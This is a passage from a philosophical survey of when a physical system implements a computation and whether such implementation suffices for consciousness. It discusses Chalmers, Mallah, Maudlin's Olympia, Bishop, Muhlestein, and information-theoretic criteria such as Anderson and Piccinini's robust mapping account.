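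To show that separate regions aren't sufficient, Sprevak takes a system with several neighboring regions. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton we like. We can treat the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs and map these freely too. The regions then go through the states of whatever combinatorial-state automaton we choose, apparently passing information to one another. Sprevak says that it isn't hard to make this work for counterfactual cases too, but he doesn't show how. The three clocks suggest that it is hard, because each region would have to respond correctly to every change in the others, and Putnam's argument gives no reason to expect this.

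### A machine that copies its whole state into every part

Chalmers found a way to give each region the necessary sensitivity, and he concedes that it exposes a flaw in his definition. Suppose each of three regions contains a string of symbols. At every step, the system joins the three strings, adds the current input, and puts a copy of the result in each region, so a state [a, b, c] with input I becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI].

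Each region now has a complete record of the previous state and input. We map the string in each region to the substate the automaton would have produced there from that state and input. If someone had replaced b with b′, all three strings would have been different, and we could have mapped those in the same way. The system therefore satisfies every strong conditional and the region rule, although it only copies. Adding only the input to each string, so that [a, b, c] becomes [aI, bI, cI], would not be enough, because the first region would contain no trace of b or c, and the first component of the automaton's next state usually depends on them.

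The copying system grows impractically fast. With three components, every string triples in length at each step, even if we ignore the inputs. After 10 steps a string is 59,049 times its original length, and after 100 steps about 5 × 10^47 times. With n components, strings grow by a factor of n at each step, so a component that starts with k possible values needs k^n after one step and k^(n²) after two. An automaton complex enough to describe a mind would have far more than three components. Chalmers estimates that the copying system would fill the known universe after as many steps as a brain takes in a fraction of a second.

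Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system will pass his test in this way. But he thinks his definition should exclude the copying system even as a mere possibility, because it has the wrong causal structure. The case also matters for computational sufficiency. If implementing the right computation logically guarantees a mind, an imaginary copying system of the right kind would have one. But if the guarantee is only a law of nature, it need not hold for a system that nature doesn't allow.

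However, Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* describes a smaller counterexample, an ordinary weighing scale with a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before. The pointer's position shows exactly which weights are on the scale. If each weight stands for a binary digit, we can label every pointer position "prime" or "not prime" to match the number the weights represent. The weights sit in different places, so they satisfy the region rule. We can also choose separately for each weight whether its presence means 1 or 0. With eight weights and a suitable choice, the empty scale stands for 00010001, which is seventeen, and the scale "computes" that seventeen is prime.

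The scale performs only one step, so it doesn't run anything like a mind. Size is also a problem, because with N weights the pointer needs 2^N distinguishable positions. Eight weights need 256, but 300 would need about 2 × 10^90. Still, false implementations of modest computations exist in real kitchens and laboratories, and Chalmers's remarks about the size of the universe might lead readers to overlook them.

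Chalmers suggests two repairs but doesn't work out either. The first is a uniformity clause, which would require the same causal mechanism to underlie every occurrence of a given transition. In the copying system, very different strings can all count as A = 1, so the transition from A = 1 to A = 0 takes many forms. But the system arguably has only one mechanism, since it does the same joining and copying every time. Ordinary computers also aren't uniform at every level of detail. A working adder could use transistors in one half and mechanical relays in the other. We would need a way to tell acceptable variety from unacceptable variety, which is close to the question we started with.

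The second repair is to require that the states be causally relevant, but it isn't clear what they should be relevant to. If they must be relevant to the system's output, the requirement excludes the machine that really tests for primes but always outputs 0. If they must be relevant to the system's later internal states, the copying system passes, because every symbol in every string affects what all the regions contain next.

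### Limits on what a physical state reveals

Mallah proposes a more exact repair. He keeps the strong conditionals and the components but replaces the region rule with two rules about information.

1. Take the physical states that we map to a component's present value. Even with full knowledge of how the system works, one must not be able to infer from them the earlier values that determined this one, unless the component's value alone is enough to infer them.
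2. Those physical states must not reveal the present values of the other components either.

The weighing scale breaks the first rule. The formal result is only "prime" or "not prime", but the exact position of the pointer reveals every digit of the number. The copying system breaks both rules, because each region contains a record that lets us work out everything else. A clock with a dial also breaks both rules.

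The second rule also excludes some descriptions that the first might allow. Suppose one physical variable takes values from 0 to 255 and determines the value of another. The second rule prevents us from describing the first variable as eight separate bits and the second as a test of whether those bits encode a prime number, because all eight bits depend on a single quantity, and measuring it gives all of them at once.

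Taken literally, the rules would exclude many good computers. In the three-wire circuit, C becomes 0 if either A or B was 0. The voltage on C's wire might be 0.1 volts when only A was 0 and 0.2 volts when only B was 0. The difference doesn't affect the computation, but it reveals more about the past than the value 0 does. Mallah therefore lets us treat a range of values, such as everything below one volt, as a single value when applying the rules. The ranges must not overlap, and their order must come from the system's own structure, so nobody can group scattered pointer positions into one range.

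Mallah's rules also count some things as independent that the region rule does not. In a grid of bits that are all 0 except for a single 1, the row and column of the 1 seem independent, but they do not have separate regions because each depends on every bit in the grid. Mallah counts them as independent because we could rearrange the rows without affecting the column. He also thinks a definition of computation should not mention space or energy. On interpretations of quantum mechanics in which the wavefunction never collapses, a computer might be spread over many overlapping positions and would presumably still compute.

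This improves on requiring separate regions, and it doesn't depend on what a system's makers intended. Mallah says that a system implements a computation if at least one mapping passes the test, whatever mapping an observer prefers. He could therefore apply his rules to the payroll computer's electrical activity, although someone would first have to suggest a mapping. The rules are weakest where they appeal to the system's own structure. Voltage has a natural order, but we could describe the same wire with a strange quantity whose order scrambles the voltages. To explain why that quantity doesn't count, we need something like the distinction between natural and unnatural states that Chalmers had hoped to do without. Mallah claims only that his basic rules are sufficient for independence, not that they are necessary.

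### Does one formalism fit every computation?

Chalmers intends combinatorial-state automata to cover every kind of computation. To decide whether something implements a Turing machine or a Pascal program, we translate the machine or program into one of these automata and apply the definition. Sprevak objects that the translation can preserve what a machine computes while losing how it computes it. A Turing machine has a head that follows instructions and a tape that holds data. The translation turns both into entries in one list and doesn't require them to be different kinds of physical part. A Turing machine's head also has to move from square 1 through every square in between to read square 15,000, whereas any component of a combinatorial-state automaton can depend directly on any other.

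We could add such features to the automaton one at a time, but other models would need different additions. Sprevak mentions MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, which uses differential equations and has no common clock. This is a serious objection to a general theory of implementation. It is less serious for computational sufficiency, because someone who accepts that view could specify the computation that matters, C, as a combinatorial-state automaton from the start. But they would then have to hope that consciousness doesn't depend on anything the automaton leaves out.

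Sprevak also asks what a mapping is. If it is a relation between physical states and mathematical objects, then Chalmers's account seems to require that mathematical objects exist. If it depends on minds, then so does implementation. Every science that uses mathematics faces some version of this problem, but Sprevak argues that Chalmers can't dismiss it on those grounds, since Chalmers keeps representation out of his account partly because it is poorly understood. Sprevak would rather include representation and explain the independence of components by what they represent.

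In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla thinks that causal structure is necessary for implementation but not sufficient. In his example, an architect orders an elevator for a two-story building. Her design is an automaton with four states (first or second floor, door open or closed) and four buttons. The engineer delivers a box with a working door, but the box never moves, and its "up" and "down" buttons only switch a red light off and on. The engineer says the box has exactly the causal structure of her design, but it doesn't implement the design because it can't move between floors.

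On Rescorla's view, a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it. He converts the model into a set of states, a set of inputs, a rule for moving between states, and sometimes an initial state. The system must be able to be in those states and receive those inputs. It must also obey the rule counterfactually and start in the initial state unless something interferes. The box fails this test because it can't be on the second floor. Rescorla doesn't define what makes a model correspond to a particular set of states, leaving that to how scientists and engineers use the model. He compares a model to a recipe, which has meaning only because people use its words in a certain way, although whether a cook has added salt is still an objective matter.

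This seems right about elevators, and it makes virtual memory easy to handle. Rescorla thinks that scientific practice usually leaves open whether a memory location is a fixed physical place, and that a computer designer can stipulate an answer. A stipulation about consciousness would be much harder to accept. If C's memory locations are physical places on one reading and movable addresses on another, a computer might implement C on only one reading. A defender of computational sufficiency would then need to specify which reading matters, and couldn't settle that by engineering convention.

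### Counting the automata that remain

Since the clock and dial defeat strong conditionals on their own, many philosophers regard the appeal to counterfactuals as inadequate. Counting the automata it excludes provides a partial defense. An automaton with eight states and no input can have any of 8^8, or 16,777,216, tables, because each state can lead to any of the eight. A physical system with eight states that always moves between them in the same way can match at most 8!, or 40,320, of these tables (about 0.24 percent), because there are only that many ways to give each state a different label. With sixteen states the proportion is at most one in about 880,000, and it approaches zero as the number of states grows.

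Requiring separate components further reduces the number of tables a system can match. Suppose the eight physical states come from three regions with two states each. There are six ways to match the regions with A, B and C, and eight ways to choose which state of each region counts as 1. That makes 48 labelings, so the system can match at most 48 of the nearly 17 million tables, and the tables it matches all describe the same structure under different names.

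The counting argument works only for a fixed, finite list of physical states. A clock that never repeats has as many states as we want, and adding a dial lets it implement every table. We can also group a real object's states in many ways, and each grouping may yield a different automaton. *What does it mean for a system to compute? (2025)* argues that many systems perform infinitely many different computations, depending on how we decode their variables. This is compatible with the counting argument, since an infinite collection can still be a vanishingly small part of a larger one.

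Some philosophers want a reply to triviality arguments to show that each system implements only one computation, or very few. Showing that it implements only a small proportion of all computations won't satisfy them. For computational sufficiency, which computations a system implements matters more than how many. If the payroll computer's circuits implement C, it makes no difference that they don't implement countless other automata.

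## Can parts that do nothing matter to experience?

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock because they cover what a system would do in situations that never arise. But what a system would do often depends on parts that are currently idle. If computational sufficiency is true, whether the system is conscious now can depend on those parts. This is hard to believe, since a pain seems to be something that is happening, and an idle part seems to contribute nothing to it.

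Both answers have a problem. If an experience depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances, then removing an unused part can end the experience without changing anything that happens. If it doesn't, then going through the right sequence of states is enough for the experience, and Putnam's method can find that sequence in a rock.

### Maudlin's three premises

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims cannot all be true:

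1. Sufficiency: for any conscious state, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine has that state while it runs the program on that tape through a certain series of steps.
2. Necessity: a system can have that state only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: a system's conscious state at a time depends entirely on its physical activity at that time. Two systems with exactly the same activity over a period have the same experiences over that period.

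The first claim is a version of computational sufficiency. Maudlin includes the second because a computational theory of consciousness would have little point if something with no interesting computational structure could be conscious. He supports the third by noting that experiences have dates (a toothache can start at 12:05) and that stimulating part of the brain produces an experience then and there. He needs only its modest consequence that an inert object with no causal connection to a system can't create or destroy the system's experience.

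Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running the program. He doesn't appeal to the feeling that clockwork and water can't be conscious, and he finds a toothache produced by water in pipes no more mysterious than one produced by neurons.

### Olympia

Suppose a machine called Klara runs the program for a toothache. Maudlin imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling or draining it.

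We can rearrange the troughs without affecting the computation, as long as we give Klara a map. We can also put one tape address in two places by joining two troughs with a pipe. Maudlin uses both methods to line up the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. Where Klara would return to a trough, he adds another farther along and joins the two.

A much simpler device can now make the same changes to the tape. An arm with a running hose travels along the row. It strikes a rod to open the drain wherever Klara would have emptied a trough, and the hose fills the troughs that Klara would have filled. Barriers keep the water out of the rest. The first four steps might go like this:

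| Step | Trough | Water when the arm arrives | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | Full | Drains it |
| 1 | Second | Full | Leaves it alone |
| 2 | Third | Empty | Fills it |
| 3 | Fourth, joined to the first | Empty, because step 0 drained it | Fills it |

The arm would move the same way whatever the troughs contained, so it computes at most a constant function. By the second premise, then, it isn't conscious.

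Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. Each trough gets a float, latched at the height the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. Beside each trough is a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood in its gears holds it in the state Klara would have reached at that step. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes the block. That copy then takes over, while another chain stops the arm. One further copy takes over if the arm reaches the end of the row.

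Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. Olympia is in a given state of the program if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough for a step at which Klara would be in that state. Olympia therefore follows the program whatever is on the tape. For example, if the second trough were empty, the second float would drop and the second copy of Klara would continue the program correctly from there.

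When the troughs contain what they should, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and all the copies of Klara stand still. By the first premise, Olympia has a toothache. By the third, the toothache depends only on the activity, which here is just the arm moving along the row. But the arm would move in the same way without the copies, and by the second premise Olympia would then have no toothache.

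Removing so much machinery might disturb something, so Maudlin also describes smaller changes. We could hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia would have lost its counterfactuals, so it should have no toothache. Or the chains could slowly rust. Olympia would have a toothache on every run until the chains became too weak to pull out the blocks. After that it would have none, although the run itself would be the same as before.

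### Is a change in counterfactuals a change in activity?

Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that the metal changes Olympia's activity by changing what Olympia would do in other circumstances. In this machine, the ball always starts in the same way and takes the same path. Removing pins that the ball never goes near changes what would have happened after a different launch, but not the path the ball actually takes.

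Another reply rejects the third premise, because some facts about the present do depend on idle parts. A working sprinkler system protects a building even on a night without a fire. If its pipes have rusted shut, it doesn't, although everything that happens that night is the same. But whether a building is protected depends on what would happen in a fire, while a toothache hurts regardless of what else might have happened. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding look more like protection. He still finds it odd that Olympia could solve a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out and stupidly with them in.

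The same issue arises for brains. Suppose a person is in agony for two seconds, during which some of their neurons neither fire nor affect any other neuron. If those neurons vanished for the two seconds, the person would scream just as before. Yet if experience requires all the original counterfactuals, the person might feel nothing. Not firing can be part of a neuron's function, but removing these neurons would leave the same absence of firing.

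A defender of computational sufficiency can reply that a brain with a few neurons missing may still run a program that makes it conscious, since Maudlin allows that infinitely many programs could do so. This reply doesn't help with Olympia, because jamming all the copies of Klara leaves only the arm's trivial computation.

### Klein's dispositional account

Some replies to Maudlin focus on what happens during a run. Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still viable. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it. On this view, extra structure isn't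 needed, so a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

The three-wire circuit described earlier shows the appeal of an account like Klein's. The components that keep C at 0 when A and B are both 0 can be the same ones that would make it 1 if A and B were both 1, so the circuit's dispositions belong to parts that are already active. Olympia's disposition to respond to unexpected water levels belongs mostly to the copies of Klara, which take no part in the run. On Klein's kind of account, jamming the copies should make no difference, and Olympia probably has no toothache in either case because the arm lacks the right dispositions. Maudlin similarly suggests that computational structure may be necessary for consciousness, provided that the physical activity itself supports the counterfactuals.

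Gary Bartlett argued in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) that Klein's attempt to save computational theories of experience fails. One difficulty for any such account is deciding how many inputs a system must be able to handle. If one is enough, a machine that can only go through one fixed series of states might qualify, and such a machine differs little from Putnam's rock. If more are required, some of the parts that handle the other inputs may be idle during the run. In an ordinary computer, for example, the processor never reads the memory cells that hold the instructions for an unused branch of a program.

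### Deleting a robot's unused branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, turns this difficulty into an argument against Chalmers. A robot called R1 looks at a red square while running a program that supposedly gives it experiences. Its input never changes. At each fork in the program, the robot takes one branch and ignores the other. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time. We could do the same to the two-state machine with a switch and a lamp. If the switch is always at "go", we can delete both rules for "stay" and the machine will run as before.

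Eventually R1 can only go through one fixed series of states. It reports a red square throughout the process. If R1 started with a vivid experience of red and ended with none, the experience must have changed at some point. But each version differs from the previous one only in lacking a branch that the robot would never have entered. Bishop concludes that the experience doesn't change.

Bishop then compares the stripped robot with R2, a robot whose states come from an open physical system through Putnam's mapping. The two go through the same series of computational states, so he takes their experiences to be the same. If R1 is conscious, it follows that every open physical system is.

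Bishop modeled the deletions on Chalmers's fading qualia argument, in which we replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. Chalmers thinks it implausible that experience would fade, because the person's functional organization stays the same. According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the deletions are different, because R1 is sensitive to its input while R2 acts like a clockwork toy. This is a fair answer to the analogy, since each deletion removes some of the robot's organization, but it doesn't explain when the experience ends. If it fades gradually, a half-stripped robot would report vivid red while experiencing something dimmer, a mismatch Chalmers finds implausible in the neuron case. He could reply that a robot with so few possible responses no longer really believes its reports.

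Bishop answers that sensitivity to input can't be essential to experience. Suppose a fault in R1's camera link fills its image memory with a red square whatever is in front of it. R1 now always reports red. Its program and the data it reads are the same as when it sees a real red square, so its experience should be the same too, much as a person can hallucinate red. However, this shows only that R1 needn't respond to the outside world. Its program would still respond to a different image in memory, unlike the stripped robot's. Chalmers can require that internal sensitivity for experience, even in a person with no working senses.

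Someone who accepts Bishop's conclusion about the deletions could also reject the step from the stripped robot to the rock, holding that the robot is conscious but the rock isn't. The robot may still have many parts that affect one another, and Putnam's mapping doesn't give the rock such parts.

### Projecting a recording onto a running computation

In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein (2013) challenges Chalmers's view that "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way". His example is a man called Woody who is emulated on a huge grid for Conway's Game of Life. A cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. In Muhlestein's version, each cell has a lamp, light detectors facing its neighbors, and a small logic unit that applies the rule.

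The experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, while feeding the emulation the signals for the scent of a rose. Woody says yes to both. Any random numbers come from a stored table, so the experimenters can repeat the run exactly. They film the lamps during the first run, then reset the grid and project the film onto it during the second. Every cell that the film lights up is also lighting its own lamp. The detectors and logic units work normally, and Woody gives the same answers.

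The grid can no longer respond properly to different inputs, because a cell that switched off when the film was bright would still look lit to its neighbors. If consciousness requires the right counterfactuals, Woody apparently loses consciousness when the projector comes on. Muhlestein then adds a device that turns off the projector if the input differs from the original, which restores sensitivity to input without affecting the run. He also imagines replacing the device with a promise by the experimenters to turn off the projector before changing the input. On this view, how conscious Woody is would then depend on how reliably the experimenters keep their promises.

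A long series of intermediate cases connects the running grid to the film. The experimenters could project onto only a few cells, or disconnect the lamps of some cells so that only the film lights them. They could also cut the power to some cells and let the projector send the right signals to the neighbors. If they did this to every cell, they would be showing a film on a dead screen. If Woody is in pain, it matters a great deal when in this series the pain stops, whereas no one need care exactly when the grid stops multiplying six by seven.

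The example has a weakness because the projector adds light. Muhlestein can dim the lamps to keep the total the same, but the causes of each signal still differ. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) described a cleaner case in *Does neural computation feel like something?* They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated at most one node and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light and replayed them through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference.

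If the light is red, the clamp supplies the missing current and all five neurons fire as they would for green. If the light is green, the voltages already match, so the clamp leaves the activity alone, but the neurons can no longer do anything else. The paper doesn't claim that five neurons are conscious, and readers can substitute whatever computation they think is enough for consciousness. We could have predicted the result from how a clamp works, so the simulation mainly makes the thought experiment concrete. Maudlin's pieces of metal are causally isolated from Olympia's arm, but the clamp isn't isolated from the neurons because it keeps measuring them.

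### Accepting that recordings are conscious

Someone who believes in computational sufficiency could drop the counterfactual requirement and accept that Woody is conscious under the projector. His experience would then not depend on a promise. But if going through the right states is enough, then the film on the dead screen, Olympia's arm and, with a suitable mapping, the rock are conscious too. Playing back a recording of Woody in pain would hurt someone. In an earlier thought experiment, Gidon and colleagues imagined replaying a brain's activity into disconnected, scattered neurons, and they treated the idea that these neurons might have an experience as absurd.

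A less drastic option is to require that the states cause one another. On the dead screen, the light in one frame doesn't produce the light in the next, so the film would not be conscious. In the running grid, the cells still respond to their neighbors with the projector on. This is perhaps the best way to keep both the idea that experience depends on activity and the idea that recordings feel nothing.

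Deciding which idle parts matter requires an account of causation that doesn't count all of them as causes. In the Game of Life, a cell with three lit neighbors turns on partly because the other five are dark, so the dark cells matter to what happens. But if darkness can be a cause, then each cell of an empty grid stays off because its neighbors are off, and we can trace any number of causal chains through a grid where nothing ever happens. We need to distinguish inactivity that another part responds to from inactivity that makes no difference. This is easy for Olympia's slack chains but much harder for an unfamiliar object.

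### Testing by intervention

To find out whether a system has the right counterfactuals, an experimenter has to change something and see what happens. Emptying the second trough would reveal whether metal is blocking the gears of Olympia's second copy of Klara, but watching the usual run would not, however many times it was repeated. If Maudlin's third premise is true, though, the metal has no effect on Olympia's experience during the usual run, so the test would reveal something about Olympia's program but not whether Olympia had a toothache.

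The answer can also depend on what the experimenter changes. Suppose the projector is on and the device is checking Woody's input. If we change the input, the projector goes off and the grid responds correctly. If we instead switch off a single cell, the input stays the same, so the projector stays on and the cell's neighbors still receive light. Woody therefore passes a test that varies only inputs but fails Chalmers's test, which covers changes to each component.

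Predictive criteria face a similar problem, even though we can measure how well one thing predicts another without interfering. In a single run of a deterministic system with a known starting state and input, every later state is already certain, so learning one state can't help us predict another. We therefore have to consider a range of runs. If these include inputs that the system never received, then putting metal in Olympia's gears can change the result without affecting the actual run. If they include only runs that took place, then whether a computer is conscious during this month's payroll could depend on which payrolls it processed last year.

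## Requiring physical states to predict the computation and no more

A clock and a dial can meet Chalmers's strong conditionals, but the clock's reading always shows exactly how far the run has progressed. The state of the automaton they supposedly implement doesn't show this, because the automaton may have been in that state many times. The warming rock's physical state also reveals more than the computational state does. Anderson and Piccinini build a criterion on this difference in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They argue that in a real computer, the physical states reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational states do, a view they call the robust mapping account.

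### The three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions on the mapping:

1. For each value of each variable in the computation, some subsystem of the physical system has states that map to that value.
2. If p1 maps to s1 and p2 maps to s2, then the physical transition p1 → p2 maps to the computational transition s1 → s2.
3. Every physical state that maps to s is exactly as informative about the computation's course as s is.

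The third condition, which Anderson and Piccinini call physical-computational equivalence, matters most. Kersten adds that the physical transitions must be lawful. He explains that a computational description is weak if it meets only the first two conditions and robust if it meets all three. For a description to be strong, agents must also be able to use the system to compute reliably on inputs they choose.

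In a reply for The Brains Blog's 2024 symposium on the book, Anderson and Piccinini say that a robust description is enough for implementation, so a machine too large for anyone to operate could still compute. Usability also requires the system to do all the computing itself, leaving none to whatever encodes its inputs or reads its outputs. This restriction is relevant to encrypted computations.

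### Entropy and conditional entropy

Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is 0.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once we know Y. We work out the entropy of X for each value y of Y, then average the results according to how likely each y is:

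H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y).

For example, the suit of a randomly drawn card has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning the card's color leaves two suits, so H(suit | color) is 1 bit.

To apply this to a computation, we pick a moment of a run at random. Let S be the computational state at that moment and P the physical state. Let K be the computation's course as seen from that moment, meaning all the computational states before and after it. We can then write the third condition as follows. For every physical state p that maps to s,

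H(K | P = p) = H(K | S = s).

Averaging over the physical states gives H(K | P) = H(K | S). The mapping lets us work out S from P, so on average the physical state can't tell us less than the computational state does. If the condition fails, H(K | S) is larger than H(K | P), and the difference measures how much the physical states give away. (Theories that tie consciousness to informational closure use a related comparison.)

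### The warming rock

The rock warms from T to T+3, and we map its four temperatures to 0, 1, 0 and 1. Suppose we look at it at one of these four stages, chosen at random. If we learn only that the state is 0, it could be the first 0 or the second, with equal probability. The remaining uncertainty is

−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

If the temperature is T, this is the first 0, and 1, 0 and 1 are still to come. If the temperature is T+2, this is the second 0, and only a 1 is still to come. No uncertainty remains once we know the temperature, and the same is true for the two 1s. H(K | S) is therefore 1 bit and H(K | P) is 0, so the rock fails the condition.

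The rock would pass a test that considered only the next state. Both 0s lead to a 1, and the only 1 with a successor leads to a 0, so once we know the current state, the temperature can't improve our prediction. If N is the next state, H(N | S) and H(N | P) are both 0. Anderson and Piccinini's condition excludes the rock because it covers the whole course of the computation, including how far it has got.

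This means treating the first 0 and the second 0 as different points in the computation, although the automaton's table doesn't distinguish them. If the alternation had no beginning or end, every 0 would have the same past and the same future, and the temperature would reveal nothing more about the sequence. The Encyclopedia avoids this problem by treating the rock's position in the sequence as information about the computation.

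Chalmers's clock and dial fail for the same reason as the rock. In the four-state example, clock readings 1 and 3 both map to A, but they also distinguish the two occurrences of A. According to Kersten, Anderson and Piccinini argue that such a construction gives only a weak description. Requiring physical states to predict no more than the computation improves on requiring only strong conditionals.

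However, the third condition can't exclude a mapping that gives every physical state its own computational state. If the rock's four temperatures map to the four states of a counter, A, B, C and D, then you can predict exactly as much from the computational state as from the temperature. The requirement of lawful transitions therefore has to exclude the rock. A rock at temperature T warms in the morning and cools in the evening, so being at T doesn't lead lawfully to T+1. A reliable clock does move lawfully from one reading to the next, and it probably implements a counter. That seems harmless, since nobody thinks a counter has a mind.

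### A noisy logic gate

A NOT gate outputs the opposite of its input. If we feed its output back in as its next input, it runs the alternating machine that the rock only appeared to run. As before, a voltage below one volt counts as 0 and a voltage above two volts counts as 1. Real voltages vary a little, so suppose that at every step a 0 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 volts, and a 1 is equally likely to be 2.7 or 2.9 volts.

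We run the gate through 0, 1, 0, 1 and measure it at a random step. If we find 0.3 volts, the measurement is equally likely to have come from the first 0 or the second. Knowing the exact voltage therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the step, the same as knowing only that the state is 0. The extra information in the voltage is only about the noise, so the gate meets the requirement.

Now suppose the circuit heats up as it runs, which tends to raise its voltages. The first 0 is 0.3 volts nine times out of ten, and the second 0 is 0.5 volts nine times out of ten. The 1s drift in the same way. A reading of 0.3 volts is now 90 percent likely to be the first 0, which leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

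| System | Uncertainty about the course, given the state | Uncertainty given the exact physical state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming rock | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Gate with random noise | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Gate with drifting voltage | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The drifting gate fails the condition even though it alternates perfectly. It would still fail if the drift were so slight that a reading of 0.3 volts made the first 0 only 51 percent likely, although the difference would then be about 0.0003 bits. Few real devices could meet the condition if it requires exact equality. We could allow a small difference, but we would then need a principled way to decide how small.

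### Faithfulness and the physics of information

According to the Encyclopedia, the third condition generalizes a faithfulness requirement that James Ladyman and colleagues proposed in 2007. In his symposium contribution, the philosopher Marcin Milkowski says the condition goes beyond earlier attempts by covering whole trajectories.

Physicists have a separate reason to care how much a device's states reveal. In *How is there a Physics of Information?*, Maroney and Timpson (2017) discuss Landauer's principle, under which a computation must release a minimum amount of heat in proportion to the information it loses. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the inputs are random, 2 bits go in and 0.81 bits come out, so a gate that keeps no other trace of its inputs loses 1.19 bits. But if the output voltage still shows which inputs the gate received, the gate has lost less information,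 so the minimum for an AND gate doesn't apply.

Maroney and Timpson wanted to know when a physical system performs a given information-processing task, so that claims about such costs would have a clear meaning. They propose five criteria:

1. The system has physical states that can represent all the required logical states.
2. Some controllable process can put it into each of the starting states.
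3. Its physical changes match the logical ones, including for inputs it doesn't actually receive.
4. Someone who needs the result can read it.
5. The process tolerates errors.

The third criterion excludes a trick that they credit to Ladyman. A colleague claims to have a very fast adding machine and shows you a room full of boxes, each labeled with two numbers. You name two numbers, your colleague presses the button on the box with that label, and the sum lights up. But each box may contain only a light behind a printed answer. If so, the boxes don't add, because adding requires a single process that can handle any of the inputs.

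The criteria about starting states and reading results are more controversial. Maroney and Timpson use them to exclude what they call stationary computing, in which we relabel the states of an object that does nothing as the outputs of a calculation. To choose the labels, we have to do the calculation ourselves. Ladyman agreed that a useful computer must let us set its state and read it, but he thought someone still had to explain why a system without these features couldn't be computing. Maroney and Timpson answer that processing information means informing someone. They imagine a laptop that forms by chance in a cloud of dust, types a sentence when particles strike its keys, and falls into a black hole. In their view it processes no information, although a passing spaceship could have picked it up and used it.

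This is reasonable if the question is what a task requires of the person who needs it done, but it would be a strange way to decide who is conscious. If a brain formed by chance in the same cloud, whether it felt pain would hardly depend on whether anyone could read its states. Maroney and Timpson explicitly set aside computational theories of the mind.

### Horsman's commuting diagram

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) hold that a physical system computes when something uses it to predict how an abstract process will turn out. They explain this with a square diagram that has two routes from a physical system at one corner to an abstract description at the opposite corner. On one route, we describe the system abstractly and use a theory to calculate how that description will change. On the other, we let the system change and then describe the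 result. The diagram commutes if the two final descriptions agree to within some tolerance ε.

Scientists testing a theory calculate what a system will do, let the system run, and compare the results. Once they trust the theory, they can rely on the calculation alone. Someone using a computer relies on the physical system instead. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, the user encodes them as voltages, lets the circuit run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. The user doesn't need to work out the sum beforehand, because earlier tests of the circuit give good reason to expect the diagram to commute.

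A computer therefore needs a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode and decode, at least one physical operation that turns inputs into outputs, and diagrams that commute. It also needs something to do the encoding and decoding, which Horsman and colleagues call a computational entity. They argue that without one, nothing distinguishes computing from any other physical change. Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation. The cat isn't using the computer to solve the equation, because it can't encode the problem or decode the answer.

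They insist that whether a user is present is an objective fact, and that the user need not be human or conscious. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, extend this to machines that regulate other machines. A centrifugal governor, for example, uses a pair of spinning balls to adjust an engine's steam supply. They count the engine as the governor's user and conclude that all control systems compute to some degree. They also count a bacterium as the user of its own internal signals.

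On this account, the payroll computer doesn't run the conscious computation C, because nobody encodes C's inputs or decodes its outputs. Horsman and colleagues compare a device that nobody can decode to Egyptian hieroglyphs before scholars relearned how to read them, when they were only potentially a communication. This makes sense for messages, but if C is sufficient for consciousness, the payroll computer could become conscious because someone had learned to decode it. Brains might avoid this problem, since a brain controls a body somewhat as a governor controls an engine. The robust mapping account avoids it because a robust implementation doesn't need a user.

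### Which physical states count?

An AND gate can compute correctly and still have an output voltage that reveals more about its inputs than the output bit does. Suppose the output is 0.1 volts if both inputs were 0, 0.2 volts if only one input was 0, and above two volts if both were 1. If all four pairs of inputs are equally likely, knowing whether the output is 0 or 1 leaves an average of 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the inputs. Knowing the exact voltage leaves only 0.5 bits. The gate therefore fails the third condition, even if no other part of the circuit responds to the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 volts.

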